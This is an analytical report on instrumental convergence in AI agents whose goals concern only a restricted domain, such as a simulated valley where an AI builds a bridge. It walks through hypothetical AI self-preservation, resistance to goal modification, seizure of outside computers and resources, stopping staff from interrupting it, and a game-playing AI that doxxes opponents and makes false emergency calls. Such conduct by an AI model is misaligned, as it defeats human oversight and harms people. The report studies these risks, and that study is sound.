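# Instrumental convergence in agents whose goals concern only a restricted domain

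## What it means for a goal to concern only part of the world

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals will tend to use some of the same means, such as staying in operation and gathering resources. An agent here is any system that chooses its actions for the outcomes it expects from them. Most discussions of the thesis consider agents whose goals cover the whole world. The stock example is a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible, wherever there is matter to make them from. But an agent might have preferences only about a game on a computer, one planet, or what happens before midnight. Would such an agent still take an interest in the rest of the world, because it affects the part the agent values?

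Engineers could put an AI to work inside a simulated world and copy whatever it designed there. If the AI had no aims regarding our world, it would seem to have no reason to interfere with it. Whether it has one depends a good deal on what it means for the AI's goals to "concern only" the simulated world, and people use that phrase in several senses.

### Final goals, instrumental goals and the convergence thesis

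A final goal (or terminal goal) is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues only because doing so helps with a final goal. In *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare three very different final goals: calculating digits of pi, filling the universe with diamond, and keeping one's own reward button pushed. Factories would help with all three, since they can make computers, diamonds, or walls and robots to guard the button. Survival would also help with all three. A robot fetching coffee doesn't need to fear death to step out of the path of a truck; it only needs to recognize that it can't deliver the coffee if it is destroyed. If its destruction were somehow the best way to get the coffee delivered, it would accept destruction.

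The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early statement of the general claim in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Such systems will model and improve themselves, make their goals explicit, protect their goals from modification, their measurements of success from corruption and themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. His favourite example is a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so being off is a very bad outcome by its own standard, and it will act to prevent this. In Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the robot also tries to break into other machines, copy itself onto them and steal resources.

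The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the name and the wording that most later writers use. According to Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, some instrumental values are convergent: attaining them would raise the chance that an agent realizes its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed five:

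- self-preservation, because an agent that is still around can go on working for its goal;
- goal-content integrity, because an agent is more likely to promote its present goal later if it still has that goal later;
- cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning leads to better decisions;
- technological perfection, because better technology gets more of what the agent values out of the same inputs;
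- resource acquisition, because matter, energy and computing power can serve almost any project.

Each instrumental goal is useful only under certain conditions. The case for self-preservation assumes a goal that extends some way into the future. A software agent that can duplicate itself may place little value on any particular copy. An agent that can't gather resources easily may not find it worthwhile to try. Bostrom also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge of the kind people use willpower to resist. Most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

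His wording combines two claims, as the philosopher David Thorstad points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). The first is that certain things would help agents with a wide range of goals, and the second is that those agents will in fact pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He concludes that the leading arguments, informal and mathematical, fail to show that AI agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree. An agent with a single restricted goal has, by stipulation, no concern for fairness to weigh against that goal, which removes part of the gap between the two claims. But an event might still help such an agent without the agent ever pursuing it, for instance because the agent doesn't know the event is possible.

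### Five ways to restrict a goal

Call the part of the world, or the abstract object, that an agent's final goal is about its domain, and call everything else the outside. A goal is restricted when its satisfaction depends only on the state of the domain. In symbols, let *d* be the state of the domain and *o* the state of the outside, and let *U* be the agent's utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome according to how much the agent values it. The goal is restricted if

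*U*(*d*, *o*) = *U*(*d*, *o*′)

for every *d* and any two outside states *o* and *o*′. Hold the domain fixed, change anything else, and the agent values the result exactly as before. This is the condition that Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, state for one region of the universe at a time: an agent is indifferent to a region if its utility function does not depend on that region's state.

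How much of the world a goal concerns is separate from how modest the goal is. Bostrom's agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips has a modest but unrestricted goal, because paperclips anywhere would count. An agent that wants the best possible garden on one particular hectare has a restricted goal with no upper limit.

The most literal way to restrict a goal is to a region of space. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence whose final goals concern only what happens in some small volume, such as the space its home planet occupies. He argues that it would still have reasons to gather resources from the rest of the cosmos. It could build computers there to work out better uses of the space it values, and defences to keep that space safe.

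A goal may instead concern a simulated environment, often a toy world, meaning one much simpler than ours. Examples include a chess program that values only positions on a virtual board and an agent that values only the simulated city it tends. Such a domain has no obvious location. One can identify the city with the memory chips that store its current state, which makes the domain an oddly shaped region of space. One can also define the city as whatever follows from its starting state and rules, no matter which machine computes it.

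On that second description, the city is a mathematical object, and mathematical objects are a domain in their own right. The usual example is pi. A goal strictly about pi would concern what its digits are, which no number of supercomputers can change. Bostrom's agent that "calculates the decimals of pi" instead wants more decimals calculated, and calculations are events on physical machines. Marvin Minsky's imagined AI, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares retell, also has a goal about the physical world. It sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, and because it wants to have a proof, it decides to consume the Earth to build supercomputers for the search.

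Goals can also be limited to a period of time. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a coming Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. He would still have reason not to break a leg on Tuesday, because it will hurt on Wednesday. In machine learning, the period is usually the episode, a fixed span of interaction after which the agent's reward is settled. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls goals that extend past the end of the episode "beyond-episode goals". An agent with none of these has a goal restricted in time.

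Finally, an agent's goal may concern only its own reward signal, the internal record of how well it is doing. Omohundro's chess robot has a register that counts the games it has won. If its goal is to maximize that number, it doesn't need to play chess, because a small subprogram can raise the number directly. This shortcut would not help a robot whose goal is to win games. When the goal is to maximize the number, the domain is a few bits of memory and excludes even the chessboard. Yudkowsky and Soares expect their agent with the reward button, whose domain is nearly as small, to build walls and weapons.

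An agent might combine these restrictions, caring only about one simulated city during one episode. How likely training is to produce such an agent is a separate question. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) expect capable systems to acquire at least some "broadly-scoped" goals, which apply to long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks or unprecedented situations. They expect this partly because developers may train systems directly on long tasks such as scientific research. If they are right, developers who want an agent with restricted goals would have to aim for them.

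### What the goal is about, what affects it, and what the agent can plan over

The condition on *U* is a condition on what the agent values, and it is easy to read more into it. Suppose the domain changes from one moment to the next according to a rule

*d*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*d*ₜ, *o*ₜ, *a*ₜ),

where *a* is the agent's action. The outside state *o* appears in this rule even though the agent places no value on it. Rain falls on the hectare from clouds that formed elsewhere, and a gardener who cares only about the hectare has to live with that. The domain is sealed off from the outside only if *o* drops out of *f* as well, which is a fact about how the world works. Nobody can establish it by inspecting the agent's preferences.

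What an agent's goal concerns is separate from what the agent can model and act on. The agent chooses among its available actions using a world model, an internal representation of how its actions lead to outcomes. This model may omit most of what *f* contains. For example, a chess program that searches through sequences of legal moves loses its game if someone pulls the plug, but its model doesn't include the plug and none of its moves could protect it. An agent may also be able to model and act on much that its goal does not concern. A woman who wishes that her late grandfather had had a happy childhood knows a great deal about the present world and can act on it freely, but her wish concerns only his childhood, which she cannot change.

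Calling an agent's goal restricted does not specify whether anything outside the domain affects what happens inside it, or whether the agent can foresee and exploit such effects.

Much of the disagreement over chess machines comes from confusing what a goal is about with what the agent can do. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, treats it as obvious that if your goal is to play good chess, and being turned off means playing none, then you should try not to be turned off. A blogger for Responsible Intelligent Systems, a Utrecht University research project, replied in *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) that a chess program's goals have meaning only within the search space its programmers defined, the game of chess, so the program by definition cannot reach for anything beyond it. But Omohundro says at the start of his talk that he means a system that takes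 actions in the world, while the blogger has in mind one that searches over chess positions. Both machines have the goal of winning at chess, but they differ in what they can plan over. The blogger grants that an algorithm whose tactics extended past the game could be expected to find the strategies Omohundro describes. The argument "by definition" infers what the program can do from what its goal is about, which requires a separate premise about how the program works.

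### A bridge in a simulated valley

The rest of this report uses one example. A firm rents a server and runs a simulation of a valley on it, with a river, timber, stone, wind and simplified physics. An AI runs on the same server, and its only final goal is that a sturdy bridge stand across the river in that valley. It attaches no value to bridges anywhere else, to the firm, or to its own continued existence. It ordinarily acts by quarrying, cutting, carrying and building inside the simulation. Its domain is the valley, so the server, the building that houses it and everyone in the building are outside the domain.

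Whether this AI would care about the power supply depends on whether halting the server affects the valley. Caring here means being willing to spend some effort on something because of what it does for the bridge. If a power cut stops the valley along with the AI, it may leave the bridge half built. Electricity then seems to matter to the bridge much as timber does, and a backup generator would be worth some trouble. But if the valley is whatever follows from its rules and starting state, a power cut only prevents the firm from seeing the rest of what happens there.

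The staff can affect the run in more ways than a power cut can. They may stop it because the budget has run out, flood the valley to see what happens, give the AI a different goal, extend the rental, or leave the run alone. An agent that took an interest in the staff would therefore have something to gain from influencing them as well as something to fear from them. In Bostrom's terms, both self-preservation and goal-content integrity are at stake.

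Other computers pose no threat to the bridge, so the AI would want them only for what they could add. More processing power might let it test thousands of designs before building, and a second machine could hold a copy of the valley in case the first one failed. How much this would help depends on how good the bridge already is and whether the AI could use results from other machines in its decisions.

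In all three cases, the AI would also have to know, or be able to find out, that the server exists, and be able to affect things beyond the valley. We can't tell from the description of its goal whether it meets either condition.

There are three views about what such an agent would do. The first is that an agent that wants the bridge has a reason to act on the power, the staff and the other computers if they affect the bridge. The second is that the goal is about an abstract computation that the server merely reproduces, and since nothing done to the server changes that computation, the agent has no reason to act on the physical world. The third is that an agent whose world model contains only the valley cannot form a plan that involves anything outside the valley, whatever its goal is about.

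## First view: a causal link to the outside is enough

The first view starts from the fact that nothing in the bridge-building AI's goal sets causes inside the valley apart from causes beyond it. Step by step, the argument is:

1. The agent ranks outcomes only by the state of its domain.
2. Something in the outside affects that state.
3. The agent can influence that thing and knows how.
4. The agent chooses the plan with the best expected outcome by its own ranking.
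5. So if some plan that works through the outside is better for the domain than every plan that leaves the outside alone, the agent will act on the outside.

The agent doesn't have to value the outside at any step. Its indifference makes interference easier, because the agent has no objection of its own to changing things it doesn't care about.

Suppose an AI plays an online shooting game and wants only to win. The matches exist entirely on the game's servers, but the opponents are people at keyboards, and people play worse when they are frightened or distracted. An AI that understood this could gain an advantage by tracing the players' internet addresses, identifying them, breaking into their relatives' computers for embarrassing photographs and mentioning these in the game's chat. It might even make a false emergency call to send armed police to an opponent's home. Typing in the chat is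 an ordinary move in the game, so the AI could begin to influence the outside world without special access to it.

The two mathematical examples work in the same way. Bostrom argues that an agent whose final goal is to calculate decimals of pi would often have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to eliminate threats to itself and its goals. Human beings might be threats, and their bodies are certainly physical resources. He accepts that someone might arrange matters so that the agent could calculate the most digits by promoting human welfare, but the agent would try to destroy humanity as soon as it expected this to produce more digits than cooperating.

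*Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, describes a more extreme version of Minsky's story, in which the AI converts all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware and kills everyone. The extra hardware serves only to make the AI more likely to find a proof, if one exists. The entry credits Minsky only tentatively.

A proof, unlike the digits of pi, can be finished, but the machine might keep working after finishing it. Bostrom's example of an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips shows why. After making them, the agent could use spare resources to repeatedly check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but as long as the agent has no better use for the resources, a tiny gain in certainty is enough reason to check again. An AI that has finished a bridge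 could likewise keep testing the bridge's sturdiness.

This argument depends on how many resources an agent must use outside its domain to advance its goals inside it. Bostrom expects this amount to fall steeply for an advanced agent, since it could open up much of the universe by building and launching one self-reproducing space probe. Even an agent that cares only about its home planet might then find expansion worthwhile. Discounting the future wouldn't necessarily stop it, because the agent would discount the resources it will use later as well as the later benefits. But expansion may not be worthwhile for a latecomer whose rivals already hold everything within reach.

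### A model with regions and resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned the informal argument into a set of theorems. Thorstad notes that most theorems about power-seeking build on a different model, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which concerns how many ways of assigning rewards favour keeping options open. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, which divides the world into regions, is better suited to restricted goals because it directly covers an agent that places no value on part of the world.

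The universe in this model consists of *n* regions. At each time step, region *i* is in some state *sᵢ*, and the agent chooses an action *aᵢ* for every region at once. What happens next in a region depends only on its present state and on what the agent does there:

next *sᵢ* = *Tᵢ*(*aᵢ*, *sᵢ*).

The regions affect one another only through the agent's pool of resources. Before each step, the agent divides as much of the pool as it likes among the regions, and the resources it allocates to a region determine which actions it can take there. Each action then returns resources to the pool, possibly more or fewer than it used. A resource can be fuel, raw material, or a technology. To represent space travel, for instance, one can give the agent only ineffective actions in a distant region until it has spent the resources the journey requires.

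Eventually the agent halts everywhere, and its utility is the sum of what it assigns to the regions' final states:

*U*(*s*) = *U*₁(*s*₁) + … + *Uₙ*(*sₙ*).

The agent adopts a strategy with the highest total utility among those the rules permit. An agent with a restricted goal is indifferent to every region outside its domain, so *Uᵢ* is constant there and the agent acts there only to obtain resources for use elsewhere.

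An action is null if it yields no resource that the agent didn't put in. Mining coal is not a null action, but burning it for heat in the region the agent cares about may be. A cheap lunch is a series of actions in one region in which every step returns all the resources it used and at least one step yields something new. If the series needs no resources to begin with, it is a free lunch. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have in mind things like solar panels, which take energy to make and later give back more. Taken literally, their definition is stricter than this example, because not every step in making and using a solar panel returns the resources it used. A cheap lunch is compatible with the agent's plans for other regions if it uses only resources that those plans leave free.

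In Lemma 1, an agent has a workable strategy that takes only null actions in some region *i*. If there is a compatible cheap lunch in that region, the agent can add it to the strategy and still do everything it planned elsewhere, because a cheap lunch never leaves the pool of resources smaller. The other regions end up in the same states as under the old strategy, so if the agent is indifferent to region *i*, the new strategy is exactly as good as the old one.

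It follows that if an optimal strategy is compatible with a cheap lunch in a region to which the agent is indifferent, then some optimal strategy takes a non-null action there (Theorem 1). This conclusion is weak, because a strategy that leaves the region alone may be just as good, and the model has no rule for breaking ties. But the theorem does mean that to guarantee the agent will stay away, someone would have to check that no series of actions in the region is a compatible cheap lunch. With a free lunch, the result doesn't depend on what the agent values elsewhere.

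Theorem 2 gives conditions that break the tie. Let *u* be the most value the agent can achieve in all the other regions without any resources from region *i*. Suppose that some strategy for those regions would achieve more than *u*, and that a compatible cheap lunch in region *i* would supply the resources it needs, when it needs them. Then every optimal strategy takes a non-null action in region *i*. This is because the two plans together are worth more than *u* plus the constant that the agent assigns to region *i*, while a strategy with only null actions there can't be worth more than that sum.

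Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares somewhat about region *i*. Let Δ be the largest difference that the region's state can make to the agent's utility. If the strategy for the other regions is worth more than *u* + Δ, every optimal strategy still takes a non-null action in region *i*.

A non-null action need not be violent or even unwelcome, since buying something would count. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect an agent of this kind to trade and cooperate as long as it gains more that way than by force or other means. They address their argument to writers who hold that intelligent machines will be ethical because cooperation benefits the machines. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this is right only while the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

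### The bridge as a case with two regions

Let one region be the valley and the other be everything else. The best bridge the AI can build using only what the valley offers is worth 6 to it. It could build one worth 10 if it had time on a second computer, which is outside the valley. The AI assigns the outside a constant value *k* whatever happens there, so it compares 10 + *k* with 6 + *k*. The constant cancels, and the AI takes the computer.

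Now suppose that the AI loses something by disturbing the outside. If it loses 3, it still takes the computer, because 7 is more than 6. If it loses 4, it has no preference, and if it loses more than 4, it leaves the computer alone. Theorem 3 gives the same threshold, since 10 exceeds 6 + Δ exactly when Δ is below 4. But Δ measures the largest difference that any change in the outside could make, so the theorem can fail to apply even when the AI would take the computer. For example, an AI that would lose 9 if the outside were in ruins, but only 1 by taking one computer, has a Δ of at least 9, so the theorem doesn't apply, yet the AI still takes the computer.

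Acting on the outside could lower the AI's utility in two ways. Designers could give the AI a utility function that penalizes changes to the outside, but then its goal would no longer be restricted, because its utility would depend on the state of the outside. Or the staff might notice what the AI is doing and retaliate by flooding the valley. An AI with a purely restricted goal would take that into account, since a flood damages the bridge. If a failed attempt to take the computer would leave it with a bridge worth 0, it should try only if its chance of success is above 60 percent, since 10 × 0.6 = 6. If failure would not lower its utility, any chance of success would be enough.

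### A universe of bits

The case with two regions has a single resource and a single decision. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also give an example, the Bit Universe, in which the agent can keep extracting resources until a region is exhausted. Each region contains *m* positions, each holding a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy, or it can spend one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible, with each region's count weighted by how much it cares about that region.

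Suppose the agent cares about a region containing four 0s and is indifferent to a second region with four bits still in order. Using only the first region, it could burn two bits and use the energy to turn the other two into 1s. If it burns all four bits in the second region instead, it can turn all four 0s into 1s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove more generally that, as long as at least *m* bits elsewhere start as 0, every optimal strategy burns all the bits, or all but one, in the region the agent is indifferent to.

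The proof assumes that an optimal strategy has left two bits unburned in the region the agent is indifferent to, and reaches a contradiction by improving on that strategy. If a 0 remains somewhere the agent cares about, the agent can burn one of the two spare bits and use the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. If no such 0 remains, the agent must have burned a bit it valued, because the region it is indifferent to has supplied energy for at most *m* − 2 changes and there were at least *m* zeros to deal with. It could have burned one of the spare bits instead and kept the valued bit, burning the other spare bit to turn the valued one into a 1 if necessary.

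This assumes that the agent starts with no stored energy. If it already had enough to turn every valued 0 into a 1, it would gain nothing by burning the other region and could leave it untouched. The agent strips that region because it has more useful work to do than energy to do it. Whether a real agent with a restricted goal is in that position depends on how much its domain can still be improved. A bridge that extra computing could not improve is like a region already full of 1s.

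Caring about a region doesn't protect it in the Bit Universe either. An agent that gives a region positive weight will leave at most one 0 in it, because whenever two remain, it can burn one to change the other. If people live there and want certain bits to be 0, the agent will override them.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that anyone who expects a powerful machine to ignore humanity has to show that Earth's resources aren't worth the effort of taking them. They think this would be hard to show, since an average square metre of land receives on the order of 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and its plants and other living matter hold on the order of 100 million joules. The agent could take energy from both Earth and space, so the fact that space holds far more doesn't show that it would leave Earth alone.

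### Causal paths from the decision back to the goal

Causal influence diagrams are a more general way than regions and resources to describe how the outside might matter. Such a diagram has a node for the agent's decision, a node for its utility and nodes for other variables, with arrows showing which of them directly influence which. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects how well the students do in a test, so attendance is both worth controlling and possible to control. The lecturer would also gladly control how many students fall ill, but the decision has no effect on illness.

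An earlier definition had required only that control would be worth having. By that standard, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if no move could bring this about. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) combined the two requirements in what they call an instrumental control incentive. Let *X*(*d*) be the value that some variable *X* would take if the agent made decision *d*. Let *U*(*X*(*d*)) be the utility that would result if *X* alone took that value and the agent's actual decision had all its other effects as usual. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on *X* if, for every optimal policy and some alternative decision *d*,

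E[*U*(*X*(*d*)) | *c*] ≠ E[*U* | *c*],

where E is the expected value and *c* is what the agent knows when it decides. In other words, it would matter to the agent if it could choose its influence on *X* separately from everything else its decision does.

For example, the AI in the valley might be able to order a backup generator for the server, which would raise the chance that the power lasts until the bridge is finished from 50% to 100%. The AI assigns 10 to a finished bridge and 0 to an unfinished one, and the effort of arranging the generator lowers its utility by 1 whether or not the bridge is finished. It orders the generator because doing so has an expected utility of 9, compared with 5 otherwise. To test for an instrumental control incentive on the power supply, we keep the effort but give the power the same chance of lasting as it would have without the generator. The expected utility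 is then 5 − 1 = 4. Since this differs from 9, the AI has an instrumental control incentive on the power supply. The generator's noise may annoy the neighbours, but if their annoyance never affects the bridge, the AI has no such incentive on their mood, even though every optimal policy changes it.

Everitt and colleagues prove that one can test for these incentives by looking at the arrows. A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on *X* if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision to *X* and on to the utility. For the bridge, the path runs from the decision to the power supply, then to the valley and finally to the utility. In their own main example, a system recommends posts and receives utility for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, and those influence the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to make its users more emotional if emotional people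 are easier to predict. (It would have no such incentive if its objective counted only the clicks predicted for the original, uninfluenced user.)

A diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one model with those arrows contains it, though other models with the same arrows may not. For example, if the server's power is certain to last with or without a generator, the AI doesn't order one, both sides of the formula equal 10, and there is no incentive. The path is still in the diagram, because an arrow allows for an effect without fixing its size. A path therefore doesn't prove that there is an incentive, but if there is no path, no model with that diagram contains one.

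An agent may have this incentive and not act on it. Suppose the power has a 99 percent chance of lasting without the generator. The AI then expects 9.9 if it does nothing and 9 if it orders the generator, so it does nothing. If the power were certain to last without the generator, the AI would expect 10. Because 10 differs from 9.9, the AI has an instrumental control incentive on the power supply, but the gain of 0.1 doesn't justify an effort of 1. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't be used to compare the strength of incentives.

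In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention in a way that is closer to the ordinary idea of pursuing something. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good had it been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. A man who burns down his garage for the insurance money intends to get the money, because he wouldn't start the fire if the money were coming anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the neighbour's car that burns with it. By the same test, a robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee intends to stay on. Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical criterion as the instrumental control incentive, which requires that the agent can influence the outcome and that the outcome influences the agent's utility.

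So a causal link is enough to make an interest in the outside possible, if the link runs from the agent's decision to the outside and back to the domain. Whether the agent takes an interest, and how much it acts on it, depends on the quantities involved.

### When the agent cannot reach the outside

In one thought experiment, the universe has two halves. People live in the left half and an AI operates in the right. At the beginning, the people give the AI its utility function. After that, nothing the AI does can affect the left half, and neither side learns anything about the other until the end of time. Each side assigns a utility to the history of each half, and its total utility is the sum of the two.

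An AI that judges actions by what they cause would have no instrumental reason to seek power over these people or to kill them. It can't affect the left half, so that half adds a fixed amount to its expected utility whatever it does, and there is no conflict over resources. This holds even if the AI cares a great deal about the left half, and even if its goals are badly at odds with the people's. The case differs from that of a restricted goal, where the agent may be able to affect the outside but places no value on it.

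Such an AI can still have convergent instrumental goals. An agent that is alone in its half of the universe can benefit from survival, better reasoning, better technology and more resources, all of which are on Bostrom's list and none of which requires anyone else to exist. The thought experiment is an objection to the inference that people will come to harm because a capable AI with convergent goals exists in the same universe. That inference may usually hold, but it also needs a causal route from the AI to the people.

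This is only partly reassuring, because the AI could use its computers to simulate people and harm them. An AI whose decision theory doesn't judge actions only by what they cause might also commit itself to making things as bad as possible for the people, by their own standards, unless they met its demands. Getting the AI to do anything good with its half would be as hard as ever. In most cases, a mistake in its utility function would simply make that half worthless.

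### What the models take for granted

The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model knows exactly how every region responds to every action. They call this assuming a more or less omniscient system and admit that it may have little bearing on what a practical algorithm would find. They are still confident that a sufficiently powerful system would take the same resources if it could work out how, but we can't tell from their model at what point a limited agent would start doing so. Carey and colleagues likewise assume only that the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it attain its goals.

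A causal diagram can represent either the world or the agent's beliefs about it, and the two may differ. Ward and colleagues retell a philosophers' story about Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. A causal path led from his driving to his uncle's death, but his beliefs didn't include that path, so he didn't intend the death. Similarly, an AI could overload the server with elaborate calculations about the bridge and cut off its own power without any plan involving electricity.

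The theorems also concern only optimal strategies, for which a gain of any size is enough. Theorem 2 would apply whether the second computer raised the bridge's value from 6 to 10 or only to 6.001. An agent that settles for the first plan worth at least 6 might never touch the outside, though it could also do so, since building a powerful maximizing machine is one way to reach a modest target, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out. Utility in the model depends only on the final state, so the agent loses nothing by taking a very long detour. An agent whose goal concerned a single episode would have to get its resources and use them before the episode ended. The theorems therefore do little to answer Thorstad's doubts about how much power an agent would seek.

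The assumption that the regions are separate fits the bridge least well. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that real physics has no such built-in boundaries. In their model, additional resources can never hurt the agent, because it can leave them unused and nothing it does in one region affects another. The agent is also separate from all the regions, so the model can represent its destruction only through a special rule, such as one that removes all its effective actions once a certain region enters a certain state.

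The server's memory chips record the position of the river and the half-built piers, so anything that rewrites those chips changes the valley directly, without passing through a pool of resources. The AI therefore has more to gain from the outside than the model allows, because it might be able to write a finished bridge straight into memory. It also has more to lose, because a clumsy attempt could wipe out the river. Both points assume that the bridge the AI cares about is the one recorded in those chips.

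## Second view: a goal about an abstract computation gives no reason to act on the physical world

On the second view, the valley is a mathematical object, and its history is the same whether or not anyone runs it. The chips only display the valley, so the bridge is not in them. If the AI's goal is about that object, editing the memory would not build a bridge, just as changing a calculator's display would not change a sum.

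### Two readings of the same machine

This view comes from a proposal for using capable AIs as engineers. People would let an AI work on a toy world with physics and materials like ours, watch what it built there and copy the useful designs. If a copy failed, they would look for the difference in physics that explained the failure, correct the toy world and try again. Whether the AI would interfere with the people watching it depends on which of two descriptions fits it better.

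On the physical reading, the AI is a computer program trying to put the computer that runs the toy world into a certain state. A clever enough AI might work out how to manipulate the outside world, for instance by hacking into other machines to gain computing power. On the abstract reading, the AI is an abstract computational process trying to achieve a result in another abstract process, the toy world. Nothing anyone does to a physical machine affects that second process, so the AI has no incentive to act on our world.

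For the bridge, let *v*ₜ be the state of the valley at step *t*, and let *F* be the rule that defines what happens next:

*v*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*v*ₜ, *a*ₜ),

where *a*ₜ is the AI's action. The general rule for how a domain changes also contained *o*, the state of the outside. *F* has no *o* in it, because whoever defined this valley left it out. As long as the server works properly, its memory at step *t* encodes *v*ₜ.

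If the power fails after step 500, the server never reaches step 501, but *v*₅₀₁ is still whatever *F* yields from *v*₅₀₀ and the AI's next action. If an employee instead edits the memory to add a finished bridge across the river, *v*₅₀₀ still has no bridge. The server is now reproducing a different valley from the one the AI cares about.

The abstract valley can still influence our world. The spectators look at the AI's design and build it, which is one such influence, and there will be others that nobody has noticed. The proposal doesn't require anyone to block these influences, only that the AI gain nothing by exploiting them. Influence in the other direction is a greater concern, because if hardware faults changed what the server computed, the physical AI might not behave as its abstract counterpart would. Error correction could make such faults rarer.

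Such an AI would have limited uses. It couldn't work out how to stop other people from building dangerous AIs, because that requires reasoning about events in our world. One critic also doubted that its designs would work in the real world, since human engineers respect many constraints they could never list, and a toy world would leave most of them out. The proposer answered that plenty of engineering needs no physics beyond what we already know. A design that contained an agent would need a further safeguard, because that agent might not care only about the toy world.

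### Would the agent still want more computing power?

In an online discussion of the proposal, a commenter objected that an AI might want more computing power even if its goal is about an abstract process. It could probably do better by using the power for its own thinking, without changing the process. Preventing this would require an AI that wants to compute what it would do if it ran unmodified, with no extra power, which the commenter thought would be very hard to achieve.

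The proposer replied that the AI is an abstract process too, and that our world has no causal influence on either the AI or the toy world. We are only spectators watching a simulation of both. If the AI manipulated the spectators into simulating a similar AI with more computing power, that second AI would have more influence over the spectators' simulation, but the original AI would have no more influence over the abstract toy world than before.

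The commenter found this fatalistic and hard to reconcile with an agent that has preferences, and suggested that perhaps the idea was to build an AI without preferences.

The proposer explained the argument again with an example. One of the possible mathematical structures is a small world with physics much like ours. It contains an AI that runs on idealized hardware and tries to arrange the rest of that world to its liking. This world has no humans and none of their spare computers. Trying to manipulate human spectators would therefore waste some of the AI's limited computation, so it would discard the idea if it ever came up. A machine in our world that accurately simulated this AI would discard the idea too. The commenter found this explanation clearer but wasn't sure it had changed any of their beliefs.

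Let *P* be the AI's decision procedure, which takes the state of the valley and returns an action. The charge of fatalism arises because the whole history of the valley follows from *F*, *P* and the starting state, so whether the bridge ever stands is already a mathematical fact. But that fact depends partly on how *P* works. If *P* compares plans and picks the one that leads to the sturdiest bridge, the history may contain a bridge, and if *P* always returns "do nothing", it won't. A chess program's move likewise follows from its code and the position, and the program still chooses the move by comparing it with others. An abstract agent can have preferences in this sense and act on them.

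The commenter's worry is stronger when applied to the machine in our world. This machine could produce a better bridge with more hardware, but it doesn't try to get any. If it wanted the better bridge and understood that more hardware would help, its inaction would be hard to explain. The proposer's answer works only if the AI doesn't regard itself as that machine.

Like the AI alone in its half of the universe, the AI in the small world may still pursue convergent instrumental goals. If its idealized hardware is part of that world, the AI has reason to protect it and perhaps to build more from local materials.

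### Four kinds of bridge builder

Each of the two readings combines a claim about what the AI takes itself to be with a claim about what its goal concerns. These claims can vary independently, so there are four possible bridge builders.

| | Its goal is about the server's memory | Its goal is about the abstract valley |
|---|---|---|
| **It takes itself to be a program on the server** | It has reason to protect the server, gain computing power and write a bridge into memory | It has reason to gain computing power and time to think, but none to write a bridge into memory |
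| **It takes itself to be an abstract process** | It has reason to influence the server if it expects its choices to have effects there | It has no reason to act on the server |

The first view describes an AI that believes it is a program on the server and wants the server's memory to show a bridge.

Suppose the same AI now has a goal about the abstract valley. It has to submit a building plan made up of 40 yes-or-no choices, and the valley's rules determine *G*(*p*), the sturdiness of the bridge that plan *p* produces. No machine can change *G*, and a bridge that someone has typed into memory doesn't count. But the AI doesn't know which plan has the highest *G*(*p*), and it can only find out by doing physical work.

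There are 2⁴⁰ plans, or about 1.1 trillion. If the server can check a thousand plans a second, checking them all takes about 35 years. A thousand such servers would need less than 13 days. If the firm collects the plan after 30 days, one server will have checked about a quarter of one percent of the plans, while a thousand will have found the best one. The physical world can't affect what any plan leads to, but it does affect which plan the AI finds. So the AI has a reason to take over other computers, keep the power on, and stop the staff from interrupting it before it has an answer.

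This requires a goal that leaves the AI something to decide, unlike a goal strictly about the digits of pi. In the valley, the AI's submission determines which of a trillion possible histories counts.

An AI might instead have a goal about the server's memory but think of itself as an abstract process, such as an algorithm whose outputs appear wherever someone runs it. Its choices would then affect the server, so it would pick outputs that lead the staff to keep the server on or install a better machine. It might care little about any one copy of itself, but it would care just as much about the chips. If it believed that its choices had no physical effects, it would see no way to advance its goal.

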